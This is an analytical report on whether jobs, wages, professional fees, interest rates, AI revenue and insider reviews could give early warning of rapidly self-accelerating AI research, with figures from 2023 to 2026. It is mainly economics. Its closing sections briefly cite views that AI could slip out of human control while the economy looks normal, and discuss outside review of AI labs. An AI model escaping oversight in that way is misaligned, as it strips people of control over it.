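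This does not contradict the Stanford result, because a gap of less than 1% of all jobs would barely change the shares that the Yale researchers track. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job loss.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group that should show an effect sooner. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to follow people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

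Young graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared with the four previous summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate rose by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not statistically significant. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work, which gives Lambert and Schindler's explanation some support.

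A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in this survey, while payroll records show one fewer programmer, so both results could be right. The comparison with earlier summers could also hide an effect, since AI may already have reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025. The survey reaches few young graduates each month, so a small rise could be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

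National pay and unemployment figures showed no sharp change in the autumn. PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), an opinion piece on a partisan site, cites official October figures showing that unemployment had fallen to 4.1% and average hourly earnings were 3.1% higher than a year earlier.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

In November, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US published a larger figure. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers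 think the shortfall comes from firms failing to hire white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

The size of the shortfall depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, even without AI, there would be no shortfall. The figure of 700,000 lost jobs does not depend on a trend, but the losses could have other causes, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed elsewhere. That fits the Stanford result, though the change is small.

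Employers' answers also suggest that AI reduces hiring before it leads to layoffs. Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 4% of service firms using AI said they had laid off staff because of it in the past six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that the bank attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count leaves out people whom firms did not hire because of AI.

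IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports an October estimate by Goldman that AI could displace about 9% of American workers, or roughly 15 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 a month, about 25 times the monthly layoffs Goldman has counted so far. The bank also warned that a recession could speed up displacement, because firms short of customers have more reason to automate. It described the effect on economy-wide hiring as limited so far.

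Counts like these depend heavily on the reasons employers choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons stated in layoff announcements. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 121,401 planned cuts from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The monthly count fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. The threat AI poses to jobs can't have fallen 97% in five months, but the reasons employers give can change quickly. Executives may blame AI because it sounds more forward-looking than admitting they hired too many people.

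Goldman's economists have also studied what happens to people after a layoff, using a survey of more than 15,000 workers who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. According to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*, the survey has no question about AI, so the bank inferred AI's role from the worker's occupation, AI use in the industry, and whether the employer had eliminated the job. Since 2025, workers it classed as probably displaced by AI have searched about a month longer for new work than the others, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later. Before 2023, the two groups did not differ significantly.

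### What happened to pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have data on each worker's base pay. After adjusting for inflation, they found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure to AI. Because average pay can mislead when firms stop hiring juniors, they also looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new recruits.

Among workers who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, and older workers' pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were all small compared with the gap in employment.

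Wage rigidity is one possible reason pay has changed little. Another is that AI changes the mix of tasks in a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that a technology that takes over a job's simple tasks can reduce employment but raise the pay of the experts who remain, while one that takes over the expert tasks can lower pay. If both are happening, pay might hardly change. The ADP figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up the largest part of income in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI.

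Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found the reverse, with slower wage growth and no detectable effect on employment. They work at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, which published the paper in July 2026. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index based on use of Claude. Real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, relative to the other occupations.

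The 6.7% lower growth figure is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that exposed workers' pay ended up about 6.7% below where it would otherwise have been. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. If pay in exposed jobs were frozen for three years while other workers' pay rose by 4% a year, the gap would be 11%.

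Most of the effect was on low-paid workers. Wage growth was 24.3% lower for service workers and 10.7% lower for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant effect. A fall of 24.3% is too large for a pay freeze to explain, and employers rarely cut base pay, so it is hard to believe that AI caused it in about three years. The result may reflect something else that happened to low-paid jobs after the pandemic.

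The two studies disagree less than it seems about employment. Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find almost no effect when they count workers of all ages together. The disagreement about pay is real, but several differences in the data could explain it:

- The ADP sample has relatively few shops, hotels and restaurants, where many low-paid service workers have their jobs.
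- Edlich and Slok measure exposure by what people ask Claude. They cite research showing that chat records overstate generic tasks such as editing and programming.
- Their unit is the occupation, so they can't tell whether the same people earned less or different people took the jobs.

A drop in hiring of young people can't explain Apollo's result, because having fewer low-paid juniors would raise an occupation's average wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower pay growth among people who stayed at their firms, an effect in the same direction as Apollo's but much smaller. The ADP records are better evidence for the well-paid professions because they follow individuals, and Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on top earners. Neither study is entirely independent. Apollo, an investment firm, published its own paper, and ADP, which sells payroll services, gives money to the Stanford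 lab.

### A takeoff or the spread of released models

METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025. The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs was already 15% in July 2025 and reached 19% in June 2026, so at most 4 of the 19 points could be related to that acceleration. The shortfall also grew more slowly between those two dates, by about 0.36 points a month, compared with about 0.47 points a month from November 2022 to July 2025.

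The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated on 21 October 2026, suggests the same. Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment has grown 5.8 points a year more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the past year the gap was only 1.8 points. For young men, the gap was 5.2 points a year since the release and 4.2 points in the past year. The least exposed fifth employs only about 6% of the workers in the sample, so a single year's figures are noisy, but they show no sign that the divergence is speeding up.

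The dashboard also reports that, with the fullest adjustments for other causes, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, about a year after GPT-4 went on sale. The delay is roughly what we would expect if firms were slowly adopting models that anyone could buy.

| Result | Data up to | Could it reflect faster AI progress since October 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford: 19% shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs | June 2026 | at most the last 4 points |
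| Yale: no link between AI use and employment | autumn 2026 | no, though the test could miss a small effect |
| Fairlie and Wu: no jump in graduates' unemployment | August 2026 | no, though graduates may have taken other kinds of work |
| Burning Glass Institute: 1.5 million missing jobs | autumn 2026 | mostly not, since white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023 |
| Goldman Sachs: 208,000 layoffs due to AI | October 2026 | possibly in part, since employers blamed AI for far more cuts in 2026 than in 2025, though their stated reasons are unreliable |
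| Apollo: 6.7% lower wage growth in exposed jobs | 2025 | hardly, since nearly all the data are earlier |

No outside employer had access to Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 while researchers were collecting these data, so those models could have affected hiring only indirectly, for example if employers who had read about them stopped recruiting in anticipation. The surveys can't separate the effect of such anticipation from the effects of tools firms already use.

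Programming is the job market outside the AI companies that is closest to AI research, so a link with the acceleration would be easiest to see there. IBTimes Australia reports that the job site Indeed's index of American software postings rose 28%, from 61.1 in May 2025 to 78.1 in October 2026, though it was still a third of its 2022 peak. Demand for programmers thus partly recovered in the same months that, according to METR, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Falling demand for programmers would therefore have been the wrong sign of a takeoff to look for.

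## Comparing the signals: leading, lagging or uninformative

Legal fees rose in 2026 and demand for programmers partly recovered, but we can't infer much about a takeoff from either unless we know how long prices take to respond to one. One rough calculation adds up the delays between a new model and a published price. Another estimates how much a flat or falling price should change someone's belief that a takeoff has begun. Both are illustrations, and most of their inputs are guesses based on the measured delays.

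### Adding up the delays

Suppose a model good enough to do a client's work first runs inside its developer on the day AI takes over all AI research, which is day zero in the growth models. Customers then get it four months later, as they did with Mythos.

Each signal is delayed by the time clients take to adopt AI, the time prices take to change, and the time the data take to come out. Clients of freelancers may need only six months to adopt AI, since all they have to do is stop posting jobs, while IT outsourcing might take a year and law a year and a half. Freelance rates can change within a month. If outsourcing contracts last four years and their renewal dates are evenly spread, the average contract has two years left to run. If a law firm revises its rates every January, its clients wait six months on average for new rates. The official index of legal fees comes out within about two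 months, but freelance rates have no official index and are measured only by occasional surveys.

| Months | Freelance work | IT outsourcing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Contracts and rate reviews | 1 | 24 | 6 |
| Publication | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 43 | 30 |
| Pace of AI progress by then, 1.5-year takeoff | 6.7× | over 10× | over 10× |
| Pace of AI progress by then, 4-year takeoff | 1.5× | 5.2× | 2.3× |

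The last two rows apply the growth equation to two takeoffs, one that reaches ten times the starting pace in 18 months and one that takes 48 months. If a takeoff reaches that pace after T months, its pace after t months is 1/(1 − 0.9·t/T) times the starting pace.

The freelance survey could be a leading indicator of a slow takeoff but a lagging indicator of a fast one. In the 18-month takeoff, the pace of AI progress doubles after 10 months. The freelance figures come out seven months later, when progress is already nearly seven times as fast as at the start, and legal fees and outsourcing prices respond only after it has become ten times as fast. In the 48-month takeoff, the pace doubles after about 27 months. Freelance prices lead the doubling by ten months, while legal fees follow it by three months and outsourcing prices by sixteen.

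These totals are averages, and a few outsourcing clients whose contracts happened to be ending could get a lower price much sooner.

The adoption times are probably too short. Chen models adoption as an S-shaped curve that levels off when firms have automated about 80% of the tasks AI could do. If the share of American firms using AI follows a curve with the same ceiling, its recent growth implies that it takes about four years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. The Census counts any use of AI, however trivial, and a model that could do a whole job might spread faster. But adoption in six months would still be very quick compared with four years.

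These delays matter less if the capable model arrives before the takeoff, because each month of head start shortens the lag between takeoff and signal by a month. GPT-4 allows a crude check of the delays. Its six-month wait inside OpenAI began in the autumn of 2022, so by the same calculation it should have affected freelance figures in the spring of 2024 and legal fees in the middle of 2025. In Ramp's data, spending on freelance marketplaces was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024, which is fairly close, though the data measure spending rather than prices. Legal fees were still rising in 2026, so either the delays in law are longer than 32 months or lawyers were still the marginal suppliers after GPT-4.

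### How far a price should move a belief

These delays make flat prices weak evidence that no takeoff has begun, and Bayes' rule shows how weak. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after seeing the price = odds before × (probability of that price if a takeoff has begun / probability of that price if none has)

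Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a takeoff has begun, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. If prices would stay flat with probability 85% if it had begun and 95% if it hadn't, seeing flat prices multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.95. The new odds are about 0.38, or a probability of about 28%.

On those numbers a fall in prices would be much better evidence, because it is three times as likely in a takeoff. It would raise the probability of a takeoff from 30% to 56%. But the assumption that prices would hardly ever fall without a takeoff is hard to believe after 2023, because firms that slowly adopt ordinary released models also push prices down. If that makes a fall 25% likely in a takeoff and 20% likely without one, it is only 1.25 times as likely in a takeoff, and the 30% rises to about 35%.

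| Probability that prices stay flat | Belief after flat prices | Belief after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 85% in a takeoff, 95% without one | 28% | 56% |
| 75% in a takeoff, 80% without one | 29% | 35% |

Flat fees in several professions are not independent evidence, because an unreleased model would leave fees unchanged in all of them. If flat fees in five professions were independent evidence, each with the first row's probabilities, they would lower the 30% to about 20%, so the actual drop should be smaller.

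Flat prices would be more informative if firms adopted new models faster. If adoption were fast enough that prices had only a 40% chance of staying flat after the onset of a takeoff, against 95% without one, flat prices would lower the probability of a takeoff from 30% to 15%. A fall in prices would be stronger evidence if it followed a pattern that ordinary adoption rarely produces, such as fees for tax advice, contract review and market analysis all dropping sharply within three months of one model's release. If such a drop had a 10% chance of happening in a takeoff and a 1% chance otherwise, it would raise the probability from 30% to 81%. The drop would also have to show up in the price of a finished job, which can fall while hourly rates stay the same.

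### The Stanford tracker

Prices for professional work and other possible signals of a fast takeoff differ in how directly they reflect events inside AI companies and in how often outsiders get a figure.

| Signal | What it reflects | How often outsiders get a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fees | the end of the chain, after release, adoption and contracts | monthly for law and accounting, rarely for freelance work |
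| Stanford's tracker | the whole economy | monthly |
| Long-term real interest rates | investors' expectations | every trading day |
| AI company revenue | release and adoption | quarterly for listed companies |
| Pay and hiring of AI researchers | demand for people inside AI companies | irregularly |
| Direct reporting | AI's effect on research itself | irregularly |

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an "economic singularity" was near, meaning a point after which information technology and AI keep pushing economic growth higher. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* uses three of the tests: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock.

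The lab dropped the other three because they are hard to measure or interpret. Estimates of how easily machines can replace workers come too late and vary too much. Growth that official accounts miss has, by definition, no regular official source. The ratio of capital to output could rise if firms accumulate machines before automation raises output much, then fall as they get more output from each machine. The lab added measures of output, interest rates, energy use and the share of spending that reaches owners of capital along an entire supply chain.

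In the 1 July 2026 update, two of the twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

Six positive indicators are weak evidence because the scoring would produce some by chance. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, holds it flat from 2010, and simulates the range of values that chance could then produce. A value at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five indicators, or two or three of the twelve, would score mild or strong by chance.

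Because the comparison assumes a flat trend, an indicator can also score by continuing an earlier rise. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets, scored by continuing rises that began before ChatGPT. The lab deliberately counts persistence as evidence, but it is weak evidence about anything that happened in 2026.

One indicator rated mild also shows how much a rating can depend on its threshold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, an earlier version of the tracker under a different name, rated the ten-year real interest rate neutral. By July the rating was mild, although the lab had not changed its explanatory note.

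The former name can be misleading, because "takeoff" there meant explosive growth of the whole economy. A software-only takeoff could happen from start to finish while output growth, productivity and energy use stayed on trend. The lab says it chose direct measures of economic impact over leading, more speculative ones. It also averages each series over a year, so six months after a sudden jump, the average would show only half of it.

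### Long-term interest rates

Interest rates skip the whole chain, because investors can act on what they expect AI to do before anybody adopts it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In simplified form,

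r = δ + p + γ·g

Here δ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability that money stops mattering, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that growth was about to reach 30%, the rate would be 31%.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues note that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) takes the first view. It gives a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 and calls the one-year rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years.

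A modest chance of a takeoff would hardly move long-term interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a takeoff will make money stop mattering within 30 years. They should pay about 10% less for a bond that repays in 30 years, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A rate of 1.6% could easily include that increase, since nobody knows whether it would otherwise have been 1.25%. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not think a takeoff was likely, but only weak evidence that they thought it was nearly impossible.

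Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that interest rates could fall rather than rise as AGI approaches, because growth can also mean better goods and entirely new ones. If a dollar will buy a cure in ten years that no money can buy today, people may want to save more now. The objection is reasonable, but it holds only if new goods matter more than having more of everything.

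*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives another reason interest rates could rise early. In its model, households expect their share of future AI labor to depend on their wealth when the breakthrough comes. Their competition for wealth can raise interest rates well before any breakthrough and make them diverge from the returns on firms' equipment. A high rate could therefore reflect this competition rather than faster growth.

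*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major model releases by five AI developers in 2023 and 2024, and were still lower 15 trading days later. In the paper's model, this means investors lowered either their growth forecasts or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, the latter by about 0.13 percentage points. The model cannot distinguish extinction from unlimited abundance, since bonds would be worthless in both.

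Much of the result may be due to timing. Three of the releases fell between 3 November and 6 December 2023, during a rally in which long-term yields dropped by more than a percentage point, mostly because inflation was easing and investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. If yields fell by half a point around each of those three releases, the three would account for most of the average. Andrews and Farboodi test for chance by comparing the release dates with other dates, but they acknowledge other explanations are possible.

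Share prices are even harder to interpret. A company's shares could rise because AI makes its product more valuable, or fall because AI replaces that product. Andrews and Farboodi add that investors could expect AI firms to earn large profits by doing workers' jobs at slightly lower cost, without expecting much economic growth.

### AI company revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay for AI probably find it useful, and cheap open models limit how far its price can rise above its value. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026.

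This apparent acceleration could arise even if neither company's growth rate rose. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $6 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep its old growth rate once it had most of the market.

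Models that a company uses only internally add nothing directly to its revenue. Revenue could even drop during a takeoff if the company moved chips from customers to research. Chip rents could still rise, because a company whose own research had suddenly become more valuable would bid for more chips even if it released nothing. But demand from customers also raises rents, and Todd was unsure whether the rise in early 2026 was a blip caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

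### The market for AI researchers

Researchers at AI companies also sell cognitive work, but they use the newest models before release. Their pay should therefore react early, though it could rise rather than fall. If AI did 80% of research tasks and the remaining 20% were a strict bottleneck, each researcher might be worth up to five times as much to the company. Once AI could do the remaining tasks too, the company would need hardly any researchers.

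Researchers' pay might soar early in a takeoff and collapse by the end, much as teamsters' relative pay peaked just before trucks replaced them. Hiring could be a better signal than pay. If a company stopped recruiting junior research engineers while its models were improving quickly, that would be worth investigating, although the company might only be spending the money on chips instead.

High pay has other causes. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That was four months before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic began, and competition for a few well-known people is enough to explain the offers. Researchers' pay also rises with their employer's share price, because much of it is in shares.

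Outsiders can see only part of this market. American employers must file the base salary they offer when they sponsor skilled foreign workers for visas, and the Labor Department publishes these filings, but they leave out shares and bonuses. The workforce is also so small that one firm's reorganisation could look like a trend.

### Reporting from inside the companies

Measurements inside AI companies come closest to observing a takeoff directly. They are also stronger evidence, because ordinary adoption by law firms and translation agencies doesn't affect them. If an outside review like METR's would report a doubled pace 80% of the time when a takeoff had begun and 20% of the time when it hadn't, such a report would raise the probability of a takeoff from 30% to 63%. A fall in prices would raise it only to 35% if ordinary adoption also lowers prices.

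The 20% figure allows for serious errors. METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

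Todd cited a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Todd preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In the spring of 2026 he concluded that AI research help probably didn't explain Mythos. METR's November findings don't contradict him, since METR thinks AI's share grew, but an outsider relying on published staff surveys would have been slow to notice the change.

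Redaction is the other weakness, though METR could at least tell readers when Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing evidence. A company could also choose not to invite reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider embedding independent reviewers in certain AI companies, an arrangement they compare to the American nuclear regulator's. Even a regulator with full access would have to decide what counts as the start of a takeoff, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition to future work.

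### Three positions on prices

The best reason to expect prices to lead is Erdil and Barnett's argument that automated research needs general office skills. Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will be useful also supports this. Freelance spending shrank before Anthropic's acceleration, which provides some support.

The timing has been very inconsistent, however. Anyone who took machine translation's effect on translators in the 2010s as a sign that a takeoff was near would have been waiting for over a decade. Prices can change before a takeoff without indicating when it will come.

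The totals for law and outsourcing support Tom Davidson's view that economic measures lag, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow organisations. The case is weakest on the adoption delay, which Aschenbrenner's drop-in workers might cut to weeks. Even if adoption took no time, the outsourcing total would still be 31 months because of the contracts, but the freelance total would fall to 11. Freelance figures would then lag the doubling in the 18-month takeoff by only one month.

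Yudkowsky goes furthest in treating prices as irrelevant. He expects no useful economic warning even if translators' fees collapse. Kokotajlo claims more moderately that a normal-looking economy is not enough to rule out a loss of control, and Trammell and Korinek think the same of a takeoff in research.

Chan and colleagues' case is convincing about flat prices, which barely change the odds, but less so about prices that fall in an unusual way. In the 48-month takeoff, freelance figures would arrive ten months before the pace of AI progress doubled and about two and a half years before it reached tenfold, which leaves a government time to act. In the 18-month takeoff, they would arrive only one month before the tenfold pace. Their advice to prepare beforehand makes sense for that case, because a legislature would struggle to draft and pass a law in a month.
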